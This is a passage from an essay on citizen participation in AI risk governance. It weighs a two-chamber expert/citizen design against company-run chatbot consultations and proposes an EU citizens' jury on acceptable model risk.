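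In a two-chamber design, experts would estimate the risks and a separate group of citizens would consider which risks are worth taking. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes a similar division, in which experts would diagnose technical incidents while citizens would set out values, agree in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they kept within those limits. This answers much of the objection that citizens' assemblies are too slow, because the assembly does its work before and after the emergency.

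Landemore proposes a faster start, in which AI companies' chatbots would consult people around the world within months. Online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would follow, and could overrule the first results. But the companies would be running a consultation about how they should be controlled. Landemore concedes that AI models tend to flatten moral differences between societies and that a few companies would control the tools. A public body should therefore choose the questions and publish the raw answers, even if it uses the companies' software.

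The two-chamber design also has weaknesses. Experts make value judgements within the technical work, for instance when they decide which test results count as a warning, and the citizens may never hear about them. The NIH began with separate technical and public committees, but in 1978 the health secretary added outsiders to the technical one. Citizens would need the right to question the experts directly and to call witnesses who disagree with them. The government may also ignore the citizens' panel, which can lower support for the political system, as the Belgian experiment showed. A government that does not intend to respond to a panel should not convene one.

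This is still the most promising of the three for deciding what risk to accept, because it asks citizens a question they can answer and leaves the measurements to experts. The EU could test it cheaply, since it already has an expert panel and a forum for organised interests. It could add a citizens' jury, ask the jurors what chance of serious harm should be enough to keep a model off the market, and require the Commission to reply in writing before setting its own policy.
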